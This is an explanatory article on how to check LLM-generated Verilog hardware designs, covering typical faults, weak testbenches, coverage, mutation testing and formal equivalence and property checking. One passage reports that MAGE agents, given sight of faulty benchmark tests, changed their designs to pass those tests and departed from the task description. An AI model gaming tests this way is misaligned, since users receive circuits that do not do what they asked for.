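The two-bit signal `sel` can also be 3. In that case nothing assigns `out`, so it keeps its old value, and synthesis has to add a latch to store it. The answer book *Practice Problems for Hardware Engineers* (2021) says to fix this by listing every case or adding a `default`. A programmer has little reason to notice the gap, because variables in software normally keep their values. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* (2026) names latches and missing resets as the main causes of failure in its simpler tasks with registers.

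An output can also have the right value at the wrong time. Both of these lines seem to say that `done` is 1 when the state is `LAST`:

```verilog
assign done = (state == LAST);
always_ff @(posedge clk) done <= (state == LAST);
```

The `assign` version is combinational, so it raises `done` in the same clock period. The other version stores the value of `done` in a register, so `done` rises one tick later. Suppose `done` signals another circuit to read a result that is ready in the `LAST` state and changes at the next tick. With the late version, that circuit reads the wrong value. *Benchmarking LLMs for Verilog Design Flows* found the reverse error in circuits that detect a pattern of bits. The specification required a registered output, but the model wrote a combinational one, so the output came one tick early.

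Reset faults are just as easy to miss. A synchronous reset takes effect at the next clock tick, whereas an asynchronous reset takes effect immediately. In the code they differ by a few words:

```verilog
always_ff @(posedge clk)                 // synchronous
always_ff @(posedge clk or posedge rst)  // asynchronous
```

In *CktFormalizer* (2026), a model was asked to write eight flip-flops with an asynchronous reset. Its design compiled, passed the automatic style checks and made it to a chip layout, but in simulation its output was wrong in 44 of 436 samples. A design can also have the reset polarity backwards, so that it resets when it should run.

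Signedness faults come from a rule that few programmers would guess. In Verilog, if one side of a comparison is unsigned, the tool treats both sides as unsigned:

```verilog
logic signed [7:0] temp;   // holds -5
logic        [7:0] limit;  // holds 10
assign cold = (temp < limit);
```

The eight bits that represent −5 also represent 251 as an unsigned number. Since 251 is not less than 10, `cold` is 0. The line works for every temperature from 0 upwards.

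Faults in handling individual bits can survive even when the prompt contains an example that exposes them. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Errors of LLM-Generated RTL Code*, show a task that asks for the position of the lowest 1 in an eight-bit input. The prompt states that `10010000` should give 4. The model wrote a tidy list of patterns, which in shortened form is:

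```verilog
case (in)
  8'b00000001: pos = 0;
  8'b00000010: pos = 1;
  // ... one line for each position ...
  8'b10000000: pos = 7;
  default:     pos = 0;
endcase
```

The list covers only inputs with a single 1. The example from the prompt has two 1s, so it falls through to the default and gives 0. The circuit is wrong on 120 of the 256 possible inputs. The correct version uses wildcard patterns that ignore any bits above the lowest 1.

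Faults peculiar to Verilog are less common than errors in control logic and data handling. In the benchmark described in the last section, Wang and colleagues classified the failures of designs that compiled. Between 63% and 76% were wrong control logic, such as a missing state, or wrong data handling, such as an incorrect formula or bit width. Timing errors (wrong clock edges, wrong reset polarity and the wrong assignment operator) and faulty connections between modules together made up at most about a third.

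Some evidence also suggests that faults in model-written code are harder to spot than other faults. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 models to judge Verilog modules without simulating them. On the same 42 designs, the reviewers missed 28 of 504 faults that came from language models, but only 9 of 504 that a program had inserted by changing a single operator or number. Mahmud suggests that a model's fault sits in code "generated to look right", whereas an inserted fault is one visible oddity. The experiment doesn't test that explanation. The faulty designs also came from Qwen2.5-Coder models, which are weak by current standards.

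The reviewers had much more trouble with correct code. Over the full set of 114 designs, they rejected correct modules 325 times and accepted faulty ones 59 times. They often misapplied Verilog's rules on bit widths or invented timing and reset requirements that weren't in the specification. Like people, models can mistake correct code for faulty code when the language is unfamiliar. For example, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module with a faulty asynchronous reset, but they objected to a legal piece of SystemVerilog and didn't mention the reset.

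### What the models had misunderstood

Zhang and colleagues examined by hand 306 faulty VerilogEval designs from five models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo with 89 faulty designs to DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale with 17. For each design, they asked whether the model would probably have got the same task right in a language such as Python. If so, they attributed the fault to poor knowledge of Verilog, and otherwise to misreading the task.

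Poor knowledge of Verilog accounted for only about one fault in seven. The most common example was assigning a value inside an `always` block to a signal not declared as a variable, which a compiler rejects. In another case, a model that was asked for a circuit with 256 branches wrote the first few and replaced the rest with a comment. Faults like these are often easy to see, or at least easy to find with a tool.

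Most of the other faults came from a poor grasp of circuits. One task asked for a flip-flop that responds to both the rising and the falling edge of the clock. The model stored the input in one register at each rising edge and in another at each falling edge, which is a sensible start. It then combined them with OR:

```verilog
q = q_pos | q_neg;
```

If the input is 1 at a rising edge and 0 at the next falling edge, the output should drop to 0, but the OR keeps it at 1. The circuit should instead choose whichever register updated last, using `clk ? q_pos : q_neg`.

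Zhang and colleagues count such faults as misreadings that would also occur in Python, but a Python program normally has no clock edges to misunderstand. Their categories therefore don't rule out the possibility that models write parallel hardware as if it were sequential code. Some of their verdicts are also debatable. In one task, the circuit had to record each change of an input from 1 to 0 and keep that record until the next reset. During reset, the model's design cleared the register that held the previous input, so it missed a change that came immediately afterwards. The reference design kept tracking the input during reset. The task description doesn't specify which behavior is correct, and many engineers would clear the register.

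Larger designs can combine several faults. One model, asked for a receiver that collects bytes from a serial line, used an asynchronous reset instead of the synchronous one the task specified, shifted the bits in the wrong direction, made an assignment that Verilog forbids, and left out the state for a missing stop bit. Fixing the illegal assignment would let the design compile with the other three faults still in it.

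Karnaugh maps (grids that define a logic function), tables, state diagrams and waveforms also caused many failures. Each of the four weaker models had more than 20 faulty designs of this kind, while DeepSeek had two. DeepSeek also had only six faults from misunderstood circuit concepts, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B each had more than 40.

Ambiguous descriptions affected all five models about equally. One task asks for a circuit that detects any change in a signal, but ends by describing only changes from 0 to 1. The reference design detects changes in both directions, while the model's design detected only changes from 0 to 1. A model can't use hardware knowledge to work out which description the task's author meant.

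Zhang and colleagues then gave DeepSeek a library of circuit examples, tools that turn diagrams into truth tables, rules for clarifying descriptions, and a loop for testing and repairing its code. Its score rose from 139 to 153 of the 156 tasks. This is evidence against Liu and colleagues' claim that a model's initial training strictly limits its ability to write RTL, but it isn't conclusive because Zhang and colleagues designed these remedies after studying failures on the same benchmark.

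### Faults that simulation can hide

A simulator can show that the decimal counter is wrong if somebody runs it long enough and checks the result. Other faults can stay hidden even when the simulation exercises the part of the design that contains them.

Unknown starting values are one cause. Suppose the register `fault` has no reset:

```verilog
always_ff @(posedge clk)
  if (fault) motor <= 0;
  else       motor <= 1;
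```

At the start of a simulation, `fault` is `x`, meaning unknown. Verilog treats an unknown condition in an `if` as false, so the simulator takes the `else` branch and the motor starts. In a real chip, `fault` powers up as either 0 or 1, and if it is 1, the motor doesn't start. The chip may therefore work one day and fail the next, although the motor starts every time in simulation.

The test program can also hide the problem. It might use an `if` statement to report an error when `out != expected`. If `out` is `x`, the comparison also gives `x`, which the `if` statement treats as false, so the test reports nothing. The operator `!==` compares unknown bits literally and would catch the mismatch.

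Starting values can also make good designs look bad. In *What Do RTL Repair Benchmarks Actually Measure?*, Zhu and Ranawat (2026) had GPT-5.5 repair 79 faulty designs, once with only a tool's error report and once with the specification as well. When they compared simulated outputs from the first clock cycle onward, 60 repairs passed without the specification and 51 with it. When they skipped the first cycle, 72 and 78 passed. Formal proofs of equivalence confirmed 71 and 78, as one repair made without the specification passed the shortened simulation but failed the proof. The specification had helped, but the full simulation had rejected correct repairs because of their starting values.

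A simulation can also run a different design from the one that synthesis builds. Older Verilog code lists the signals that a block should respond to:

```verilog
always @(a)
  y = a & b;
```

In `always @(a) y = a & b;`, the simulator recomputes `y` only when `a` changes. Synthesis normally ignores the list in parentheses and builds an ordinary AND gate, which responds to both inputs. If `b` falls to 0 while `a` stays at 1, the simulated `y` stays at 1 but the chip's `y` falls to 0. Writing `always @(*)` or `always_comb` makes the simulator respond to every input.

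Delays cause similar disagreements. In Verilog, `#10` tells the simulator to wait ten units of time, but synthesis ignores the delay because it cannot build a gate with that exact timing. Mahmud found three supposedly faulty modules whose logic was identical to the reference and which failed only because of such a delay. Until Mahmud removed them, these modules made the reviewers seem especially likely to miss one generator's faults.

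Signals that pass between parts of a design with different clocks are the hardest case, because the problem is physical. A register's input must stay constant for a short time around each clock tick. Timing analysis can check this among parts that share a clock, but a signal from a part with a different clock can change at any moment, even as the receiving register is loading it. The register may then hover between 0 and 1 before it settles, which engineers call metastability, and different parts of the circuit may read it as different values. An ordinary RTL simulator doesn't model metastability, so the simulated register takes either the old value or the new one.

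For a single bit, the usual remedy is to add a second register:

```verilog
always_ff @(posedge clk_b) begin
  meta  <= req_a;
  req_b <= meta;
end
```

The first register's output may hover between 0 and 1, but it has a full clock period to settle before the second register reads it. The chance that it hasn't settled by then can be extremely small, but it is never zero.

The same remedy doesn't work for a number with several bits. When a counter goes from 7 (`0111`) to 8 (`1000`), all four bits change. A receiver that reads a mix of old and new bits can get any value from 0 to 15. A buffer between two clocks therefore needs a different way to pass its counters from one clock to the other.

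A design without any of these precautions can pass every test in a simulation where the two clocks happen to line up conveniently. The extra register then seems to waste a clock cycle, and somebody tidying the code could easily remove it.

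## What can simulation catch in a generated circuit?

Simulation exposes a fault only if the test inputs trigger it, the wrong value reaches a signal that the test checks, and the test has the correct value to compare it with. A testbench, the program that tests a simulated circuit, therefore has three parts: a stimulus that supplies the inputs, a reference model that predicts the outputs, and a checker that compares those predictions with the circuit's actual outputs. In a small testbench, the reference model may be just a list of expected values.

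### How each part of a testbench can fail

Test inputs usually fail by leaving something out. In *NoTB* (Alvanaki, Yang and colleagues, 2026), four language models wrote 20 designs for an encoder used in fast network links, and Claude wrote a testbench. All 20 designs gave the same outputs on Claude's inputs, although four of them fail the benchmark's own tests. Claude's inputs never triggered the behaviour on which the designs differed. For another circuit, a GPT model's testbench got stuck after reset and tested nothing, but that kind of failure is easy to notice.

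Even a professionally written checker can ignore the signal that is wrong. Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026), in *Verify the Verifier*, studied the testbenches of four blocks from OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. One block produces pulses of adjustable width. Its checker compares a pulse with the prediction only if the pulse has the expected period, and silently discards the others. If a fault changes the period, the checker therefore discards the faulty pulses and the test passes. Another block exchanges bytes with other chips over a serial line. Its checker compares the bytes but never the timing of the signal that selects the receiving chip.

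The expected values can also be wrong. Li and colleagues audited VerilogEval, RTLLM and ChipBench, and found defects that affect the verdict in 26 of 236 tasks. In nine tasks, the testbench checks for behaviour that differs from the description. In nine more, the testbench itself is faulty. For example, it may reject the benchmark's own reference design, or its verdict may depend on the order in which the simulator processes simultaneous events. In the other eight, the description is ambiguous, but the testbench passes only designs that follow one reading.

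A wrong test can make a design worse if an agent revises its code until the test passes. Li and colleagues ran MAGE, a system of several agents, on the nine contradictory tasks using Gemini 4 Argon. MAGE passed one task when it could not see the benchmark's tests and eight when it could. A design can pass these tasks only by departing from the description, so seeing the tests led the agents away from what the user had asked for. The same could happen to anyone who pastes a failing test into a chat and asks the model to fix the circuit.

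### How many test inputs are enough?

Suppose a fault shows on a share p of all possible inputs, and a tester picks n inputs at random. If the checker notices every wrong output, the chance of finding the fault is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A single set of inputs is called a test vector. The table gives the chance of finding three different faults.

| Share of inputs that expose the fault | 3 vectors | 20 vectors | 1 million vectors |
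|---|---|---|---|
| 16.5% | 42% | 97% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 2% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 16.8 million (one value of a 24-bit input) | under 0.001% | under 0.001% | 6% |

The first row describes a real fault in a generated circuit. Guo and Zhao (2025), in *ResBench*, published 56 design tasks for FPGAs, the reloadable chips described in the first section. One task computes an air-quality index from three 8-bit readings: `pm2_5` and `pm10` for two sizes of particle, and `no2` for nitrogen dioxide. Part of the calculation finds the largest and smallest reading. Khosh Solat, Hassan and colleagues (2026), in *Ask the model k times*, compared two generated versions that had both passed the official test. One of them contains these lines:

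```verilog
// this branch runs when pm2_5 < pm10
if (pm10 >= no2) begin
  max_val = pm10;
  min_val = pm2_5;
end
```

The code correctly identifies `pm10` as the largest reading but then takes `pm2_5` as the smallest without comparing it with `no2`. A solver found an input that exposes the mistake: with `pm2_5` at 254, `pm10` at 255 and `no2` at 251, the module outputs 355 instead of 354.

The minimum is wrong whenever `no2 < pm2_5 < pm10`. That is one of the six orders of three different numbers, so it covers a sixth of inputs, or 16.5% after allowing for ties. The share of wrong final outputs may be slightly lower, because rounding could hide small errors. In the solver's example, the minimum is off by 3 but the output by only 1. Even if rounding hid every error of 1 or 2 and nothing larger, the fault would show on 16.1% of inputs, and 20 random vectors would find it about 97% of the time.

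The official test applies only three vectors, numbered 3, 4 and 5 (the file has no cases 1 and 2). Three random vectors would have missed this fault 58% of the time, so it is not surprising that the official test missed it. A tester could have caught the fault by trying one well-spaced example of each of the six orders.

Khosh Solat and colleagues found similar problems in four of the seven ResBench modules they report on. In each of the four, designs that passed the official test provably computed different functions. At least one of those designs must be wrong, unless the module's description allows more than one function.

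Random testing works much less well when a fault shows on only one input value. A million random vectors find such a fault in a 24-bit input only about 6% of the time, as the table's last row shows. Trying all 16.8 million values is better here, because it is certain to find the fault and takes under three minutes at 100,000 vectors per second. But this becomes impractical for wider inputs. Trying every value of a 64-bit input at a billion per second would take about 585 years.

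Registers make the problem harder because the output also depends on earlier inputs. The faulty decimal counter in the last section gave its first wrong value at the tenth tick. A fault that appears when a 32-bit counter overflows takes about 4.3 billion ticks to reach, unless the tester starts the counter near its limit.

Two random 32-bit numbers are equal only once in about 4.3 billion tries, but a tester can set them equal with one line of code. Engineers therefore combine random inputs with cases they choose deliberately, such as zero, the largest value, two equal values, or a full buffer. Choosing these cases well requires some idea of where the circuit is likely to fail.

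### What coverage measures

Coverage is the share of a design that the tests exercised, and simulators can report several kinds:

- Line coverage is the share of lines that ran.
- Branch coverage is the share of outcomes of `if` and `case` statements that the tests reached.
- Condition coverage asks whether each part of a condition such as `full || error` was true at some point and false at another.
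- Toggle coverage is the share of signal bits that changed from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0.

None of these requires the test to check a result. The code below adds two 8-bit numbers and should set `carry` to 1 when the total is too large for eight bits:

```verilog
always_comb begin
  sum = a + b;
  if (sum < a) carry = 0;
  else         carry = 1;
end
```

When the total exceeds 255, `sum` wraps around and ends up smaller than `a`. So `carry` should be 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, and this code has them the wrong way round. Suppose the testbench contains these lines:

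```verilog
a = 200; b = 100; #1;
if (sum !== 44) $error("wrong sum");
a = 1;   b = 2;   #1;
if (sum !== 3)  $error("wrong sum");
```

These two vectors run every line, take both branches, and make the condition true once and false once, so line, branch and condition coverage are all 100%. The test passes even though `carry` is wrong both times. Toggle coverage is lower because some bits never change. A longer test that compared only `sum` could raise toggle coverage to 100% and would still pass.

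Low coverage is a clear warning, because a test can't expose a fault in code that never ran. High coverage is much weaker evidence that the design is correct, and it can't reveal code that the designer forgot to write. In the air-quality module, the faulty line gives the right answer whenever `no2` is at least as large as `pm2_5`, so a test can run that line many times without showing that a comparison is missing.

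Tests written by hobbyists and students often fall short on both coverage and checking. *NotSoTiny* (Ghorab, Alberti-Binimelis and colleagues, 2025) examined the testbenches that people submit with their designs to Tiny Tapeout, the shared-chip programme. The median score for combined line, condition, branch, toggle and state-machine coverage was about 67%. The median project had one `assert` statement, which is where a test can report an error. Only about 26% of the testbenches had both more than one assertion and at least 80% coverage. Counting assertions is a crude measure because one assertion inside a loop can check thousands of outputs, but a project with a single assertion may well leave most of its outputs unchecked.

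### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

Mutation testing measures whether a testbench detects faults. An engineer copies a working design, adds one deliberate fault, such as changing `+` to `-`, and runs the tests on this copy, called a mutant. If any test fails, the testbench has detected the fault. If they all pass, either the stimulus never triggered the fault or the checker didn't examine its effect.

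The adder above shows why this is more informative than coverage. If someone swaps the two values of `carry` in a correct adder, the two-vector test still passes, which shows that it doesn't check `carry`. Someone with little hardware knowledge can check a generated testbench this way by changing one operator in the design at a time and rerunning the testbench.

A mutant can survive even good tests if the change has no effect on behaviour. For example, replacing `a + b` with `b + a` gives an equivalent mutant, which no test can catch. Engineers have to remove such mutants before using the survival rate to judge a testbench, and recognising them can be difficult.

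Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues applied the method to the four OpenTitan blocks, using GPT-4o-mini to insert 564 one-line faults and then running the blocks' own functional tests. 241 of the mutants (43%) passed the tests. The pass rate ranged from 19% for a random-number generator to 83% for the serial-line block.

The 43% overstates how weak the tests are, because the 241 include duplicates, equivalent mutants and faults that the stimulus never triggered. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues removed these, along with mutants their tools could not handle, and had 68 left. For each of the 68, the tests made the circuit behave visibly differently and still reported a pass. OpenTitan's full test programme might catch some of them, since the experiment left out several shared tests and ran each remaining one with a single random seed. The result is still striking, because specialists wrote these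 testbenches.

The simulations had recorded evidence of most of these faults, but the checkers hadn't used it. When Claude Opus 5.5 read the recorded signals and the documentation, without seeing the RTL, it described the effect of the inserted fault in 55 of the 68 cases. A formal tool then confirmed that 41 of the 68 faults broke a documented requirement. Several of the faults Claude missed had removed a behaviour, such as raising an alarm, and a missing event is harder to spot in a recording than a wrong value.

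Claude also read recordings from the four original blocks and reported nine anomalies, all of which were real contradictions between OpenTitan's documentation and its RTL. For example, according to the documentation, disabling a pattern generator's channel resets it, but the circuit keeps running until the pattern is complete. The original circuit would fail a check against a reference model based on the documentation, while a model based on the circuit would hide the contradiction. Someone who knows what the block is for has to decide whether the documentation or the circuit is right.

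### Designs that pass the tests but fail a proof

A user who has seen a test pass wants to know how likely the design is to be wrong anyway. *AutoVeriFix* (2025) calls this the testbench's false positive rate, the share of passing designs that are functionally incorrect. Researchers need a stricter check than the testbench to measure it, and they usually use equivalence checking against a reference design.

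In *RealBench*, Jin, Huang and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write designs for the 50 tasks in RTLLM's second version. Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool, turned each design and its reference into netlists, and the commercial tool JasperGold checked whether the two were equivalent. RTLLM's tests passed 51.3% of the designs, but only 28.6% were equivalent to the reference, so 44.2% of the designs that passed the tests failed the equivalence check.

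Li and colleagues quote the 44.2% without mentioning that all the designs came from GPT-4-Turbo, an old model now. The model matters because the rate depends on how many wrong designs it produces as well as on how many the tests catch. Of all attempts in this experiment, 53.5% compiled but failed the proof, and the tests rejected 30.8%. The tests therefore missed about 42% of the wrong designs that compiled.

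Suppose a current model writes 1,000 designs that compile, and 950 are correct. If the same tests miss 42% of the other 50, then 21 wrong designs pass along with the 950 correct ones. The false positive rate falls from 44% to about 2%, even though the tests haven't changed. The real rate could be higher, because a stronger model's remaining faults may be subtler and harder to catch. A strict equivalence check also rejects some designs that a user would accept, as explained in the section on benchmarks, so some of the designs counted in the original 44.2% may not be faulty.

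Tests with better coverage still passed some faulty designs. Jin and colleagues also built a benchmark from 60 modules of real open-source designs, and wrote tests that run every line of each reference design. GPT-4-Turbo passed these tests on 9.4% of attempts but passed the proof on only 4.4%, so more than half of the designs that passed the tests failed the proof. For GPT-4o the figures were 10.9% and 8.8%, and for o1-preview both were 13.3%. With pass rates this low, the comparison rests on few designs. Because the tests were written to cover the reference design, they may also not run every line of a generated one.

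More recently, Ghorab and colleagues found an even larger gap. They removed one module at a time from Tiny Tapeout projects and asked models to rewrite it from the surrounding code. They ran code from three of the models through the projects' own tests, and 95% to 97% of the designs that compiled passed. But only about 20% of all attempts were provably equivalent to the original. Qwen3-Coder did best. Of its attempts, 86.8% compiled and 23.4% were proved equivalent, so roughly a quarter of its designs that compiled matched the original.

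The other three quarters were not necessarily all faulty, because the models received no description of the missing module and the surrounding code may not determine every detail of its behaviour. The proof method can also fail on two designs that are equivalent. But the 95% to 97% pass rate is clearly weak evidence that the designs were correct, since the median project had a single assertion.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so neither study shows how often a wrong design from a late-2026 model passes a test. The weaknesses of the tests don't depend on the model, though. The air-quality test would still have only three vectors if a better model wrote the circuit.

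### Can the design become a good circuit?

A design can give the right outputs in simulation and still be impossible to build, because simulators accept code that has no equivalent in gates. Examples include a loop whose number of repetitions depends on the data and a command such as `$display`, which prints text on the tester's screen.

*Synthesis-in-the-Loop Evaluation of LLMs for RTL Generation* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) tested 32 models on 202 tasks from VerilogEval and RTLLM, with five attempts at each. Of the 32,320 attempts, only 195 passed the simulator's parser but failed in synthesis. The most common causes were malformed code that the parser accepted, a missing outer module, and constructs that synthesis does not support. These failures are easy to find because the synthesis tool reports an error.

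A circuit that synthesises may still be too large or too slow. Fu and colleagues scored each working design against an expert's version using

cost = 0.5 × (area ratio) + 0.5 × (delay ratio) + 0.1 × (extra warnings)

The score is 100 divided by the cost, with a maximum of 100. A circuit with twice the area of the expert's circuit, the same delay and no extra warnings has a cost of 1.5 and scores 67. A design that fails any earlier check scores 0.

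When the best of each model's five attempts is counted, the share of tasks passed was on average 7.5 points higher than this quality score. Fu and colleagues' figures suggest that most of this gap comes from how tasks are weighted, although they attribute it to designs that work but are inefficient. The quality score gives complex tasks up to 24 times the weight of simple ones, whereas the pass rate appears to count every task equally. GPT-4.1 passed 76.7% of tasks and scored 62.8, a gap of 13.9 points. With the same weights, its pass rate falls to 66.7% and the gap to 3.9 points. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the gap falls from 14.9 points to 1.3. The two averages cover slightly different sets of tasks, but the designs that worked seem to have usually been close to the experts' in size and speed.

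In *CktFormalizer*, an agent using GPT-5.6 Sol produced designs that passed simulation for 47 of the 56 ResBench tasks (83.9%). Only about 57% of those designs passed the later synthesis and layout checks, compared with more than 90% on VerilogEval. Part of the difference may come from the tools, since Guo and Zhao wrote ResBench for FPGAs and *CktFormalizer* used open-source software for manufactured chips. Even so, a user who stopped after simulation would have missed that 20 of the 47 designs failed these checks.

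In Guo and Zhao's experiments, two working circuits for the same task differed greatly in size. The task was to compute (a + b)² − (a − b)². A Qwen model implemented the formula as written, and its circuit used 213 lookup tables, the small configurable logic elements of an FPGA. GPT-4 simplified the formula to 4ab, and its circuit used no lookup tables, only one of the chip's built-in multipliers.

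Weak tests can also distort comparisons of circuit size. ResBench selects the smallest design that passes its tests, and a circuit can be made smaller by leaving out a necessary comparison, as the faulty air-quality module does. The smallest passing air-quality designs used between 104 and 128 lookup tables, depending on the model. With only three test vectors, a low count could mean that the model found an efficient circuit or that it left out part of the circuit.

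## What can formal methods prove about a circuit, and what do they leave open?

Simulation tries one sequence of inputs at a time, whereas a formal tool translates the circuit into a logical formula and checks all inputs together. The user defines what to prove by supplying either a second design that should behave the same way (equivalence checking) or an assertion, which is a precise statement about the circuit's behaviour (property checking).

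### Comparing two designs

The carry bit of a small adder can show how equivalence checking works. The adder has three one-bit inputs, and the carry should be 1 if at least two of them are 1. A reference design and two attempts to rewrite it are below (`^` means XOR).

```verilog
assign carry_ref = (a & b) | (a & c) | (b & c);
assign carry_1   = (a & b) | (c & (a ^ b));
assign carry_2   = (a & b) | (b & c);
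```

The tool connects the reference and one rewrite to the same inputs and feeds their outputs into an XOR gate, which gives 1 exactly when the outputs differ. If the designs have several outputs, each pair of corresponding outputs gets its own XOR gate, and an OR gate combines the results. Engineers call the joined circuit a miter. As *Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (2025) explains, the two designs are equivalent if the miter's output is 0 for every input.

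The tool then turns the miter into a formula and passes it to a satisfiability (SAT) solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true, in this case inputs that make the miter's output 1. For `carry_2` it finds `a` = 1, `b` = 0, `c` = 1. Two of the three inputs are 1, so the reference gives 1, but the rewrite gives 0. The user can replay this counterexample in a simulator. For `carry_1` the solver proves that no such inputs exist. *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping* (2026) describes this procedure as the de facto method of equivalence checking.

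The solver can cover all eight inputs with three cases instead of trying each one. If `a` and `b` are both 1, then `carry_ref` and `carry_1` are both 1, whatever `c` is. If `a` and `b` are both 0, both carries are 0. If `a` and `b` differ, both carries equal `c`. In a larger circuit, a single deduction of this kind can cover billions of inputs.

A circuit with registers is harder to check because its outputs also depend on the values stored in them. The tool makes one copy of the logic for each clock tick and passes the register values from each copy to the next. It then searches for a sequence of inputs that makes the two designs' outputs differ at any of these ticks.

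The result of comparing two designs depends on their start states. Two identical counters differ immediately if one starts at 0 and the other at 3. *Property Checking By Logic Relaxation* (2016) therefore requires matching start states even when it compares a circuit with an exact copy of itself. But a tool that sets every register to 0 can hide a missing reset.

The comparison of Tiny Tapeout modules in the last section had limits of this kind. Ghorab and colleagues assumed that the original and generated modules started from comparable reset states, and they limited their proofs to 30 clock cycles. They warn that the proofs may miss faults that take longer to appear.

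*VeriInteresting* (2026) points out that equivalence checking also needs a trusted reference, often called a golden design. Someone who asks a model for a new circuit usually doesn't have one. The method is much more useful when someone asks a model to make a working circuit smaller or tidier, because the old version can serve as the reference. A beginner can then run the check without understanding either version. The proof only shows that the behaviour is unchanged, so any faults in the old version are still there.

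### Proving that a counter never exceeds 9

The faulty decimal counter from the section on wrong hardware code should return to 0 after 9, but it reaches 10 first. A suitable assertion is:

```systemverilog
assert (cnt <= 9);
```

YosysHQ's *Formal extensions to Verilog* describes an assertion as something the solver will try to make false. In a bounded search, the solver starts from the state after reset, where the count is 0, and considers every input sequence up to a fixed number of ticks. The counter's only input besides the clock is `rst`, which resets the count to 0. With a limit of 9 ticks, the count can't get above 9, so the assertion passes. With a limit of 10, the solver keeps `rst` at 0 throughout, the count reaches 10, and the assertion fails. The tool outputs this sequence as a counterexample.

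Biere, Clarke and colleagues introduced this technique, bounded model checking, in 1999. One of its advantages is that it finds the shortest possible counterexamples. A beginner checking a faulty design may have to read through only ten clock ticks, whereas a random simulation might run for thousands before hitting the same fault.

When a bounded search finds no error, that result covers only the ticks within the search's limit. SBY, a free tool from YosysHQ (2026), stops its bounded search after 20 ticks by default. In an exercise in its manual, learners enlarge a 16-entry buffer to up to 100 entries and work out how many ticks it takes to fill. Suppose somebody gives the 100-entry buffer five-bit addresses, which can distinguish only 32 entries. If the buffer accepts one value per tick, the addresses wrap around after 32 ticks, so a 20-tick search misses the error.

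The user also has to define the starting state. SBY does not treat reset signals as special, according to YosysHQ's *FAQs relating to SBY*. Unless the user tells the solver to begin with a reset, it may start the counter at 13 and immediately report a failure, even if the counter is correct.

Induction can prove that the assertion holds however long the counter runs. For a corrected counter, which returns to 0 when the count is 9, the proof has two parts:

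- Base case: after reset the count is 0, which is at most 9.
- Induction step: suppose the count is at most 9 at some tick. If it is exactly 9, or if `rst` is 1, the next count is 0. Otherwise the count is at most 8, so adding 1 gives at most 9.

To check the induction step, the solver searches for a count of at most 9 that leads to a count above 9. It finds none for the corrected counter, but for the faulty one it finds 9, which leads to 10.

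Induction can fail even when an assertion is true. Suppose the assertion for the corrected counter is only that the count is never 13. The counter never reaches 12 after a reset, but the assertion does not rule out 12 as a starting point for the induction step. The step fails because the next count would be 13. SBY may then report the result as unknown and show a trace that starts at 12 instead of at reset. YosysHQ explains that this means only that the tool could not complete the proof, though it looks like a fault to a beginner.

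The user can fix this by adding a stronger assertion, such as `cnt <= 9`, which rules out 12, or by having the solver assume that the original assertion held for several ticks in a row. The corrected counter can reach 13 only through 10, 11 and 12, and no count leads to 10. If the solver has to find four allowed counts in a row before 13, it can't, so the proof succeeds.

*Checking safety properties using induction and a SAT-solver* (Sheeran, Singh and Stålmarck, 2000) shows that a bounded search can also become a proof once it has covered every path that never repeats a state. The corrected counter has only ten reachable states, so such a path from reset lasts at most nine ticks. The faulty counter has an eleventh state, so nine ticks weren't enough.

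### Passing without doing the job

The next circuit also satisfies the assertion:

```systemverilog
always_ff @(posedge clk) cnt <= 0;
```

Induction can prove that a counter's value never exceeds 9 even if the counter never counts. That assertion is a safety property, meaning it only forbids something bad, and a circuit that does nothing passes every such check. *Introduction to ASIC Formal Verification* (Peters, 2026) compares this to a traffic light that is always red.

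A cover statement catches the stuck counter. It tells the solver to find a run in which something happens, so `cover (cnt == 9)` fails if the count is always 0. But a counter that alternates between 0 and 9 satisfies both the assertion and the cover statement. The user could exclude it by requiring that 9 leads to 0 and that any other count leads to the next number. Together with the starting value, these rules specify the counter completely, but they are also almost a copy of the design. A person who believes that the counter should turn over at 10 will therefore make the same mistake in both.

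YosysHQ advises against requiring that something happens "eventually". In its example, a design gets stuck until a 64-bit counter overflows. This takes centuries, but the design still meets the requirement because it does eventually continue. A requirement with a deadline, such as "within 100 ticks", would have exposed the problem.

Assumptions can make an assertion meaningless. An assumption limits the inputs that the solver considers, usually because the surrounding circuits will never send the others. Suppose a circuit must grant every request within three ticks, and its designer wants to assume that no requests arrive during reset. The designer writes:

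```systemverilog
assume property (@(posedge clk) !req);
assert property (@(posedge clk) req |-> ##[1:3] grant);
```

The second line requires `grant` to be 1 between one and three ticks after any tick at which `req` is 1. But the first line forbids requests at all times, not only during reset, so the assertion holds even if `grant` is always 0. Engineers call this a vacuous pass, and *Closing the Loop on LLM-Generated RTL Assertions with Quality-Aware Formal Verification* (2026) lists it among the risks of assertions written by language models.

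A cover statement for `req` would reveal the mistake, because the solver can't find a run that contains a request. SBY's own check for bad assumptions would miss it, because it only tests whether some run satisfies all the assumptions. Here many runs do, all of them without requests.

Some vacuous passes are harmless. *Vacuity in practice*, by Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, refers to studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, an assertion about a feature that is switched off in one version of a chip can only pass vacuously in that version.

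### Proofs that never finish, and tools that are wrong

The number of possible states doubles with each additional register bit, a growth known as state explosion. The four-bit counter has 16 states. The buffer in SBY's manual stores 16 entries of eight bits, or 128 bits, which gives about 3 × 10^38 states without counting its addresses.

Older tools represented sets of states as decision diagrams. *Bounded Model Checking* (Cimatti, 2003) explains that these can grow exponentially, so a computer's memory limited the size of circuit that engineers could check. Bounded search with a SAT solver avoids the diagrams but covers only a fixed number of ticks. Induction can avoid exploring the states one by one, as it did for the counter, but only if somebody finds a strong enough assertion. Sheeran and colleagues found that most of their examples needed little depth, but they expected some systems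 to be too deep for the method. YosysHQ can't predict how long a given proof will take and says half an hour is not unusual.

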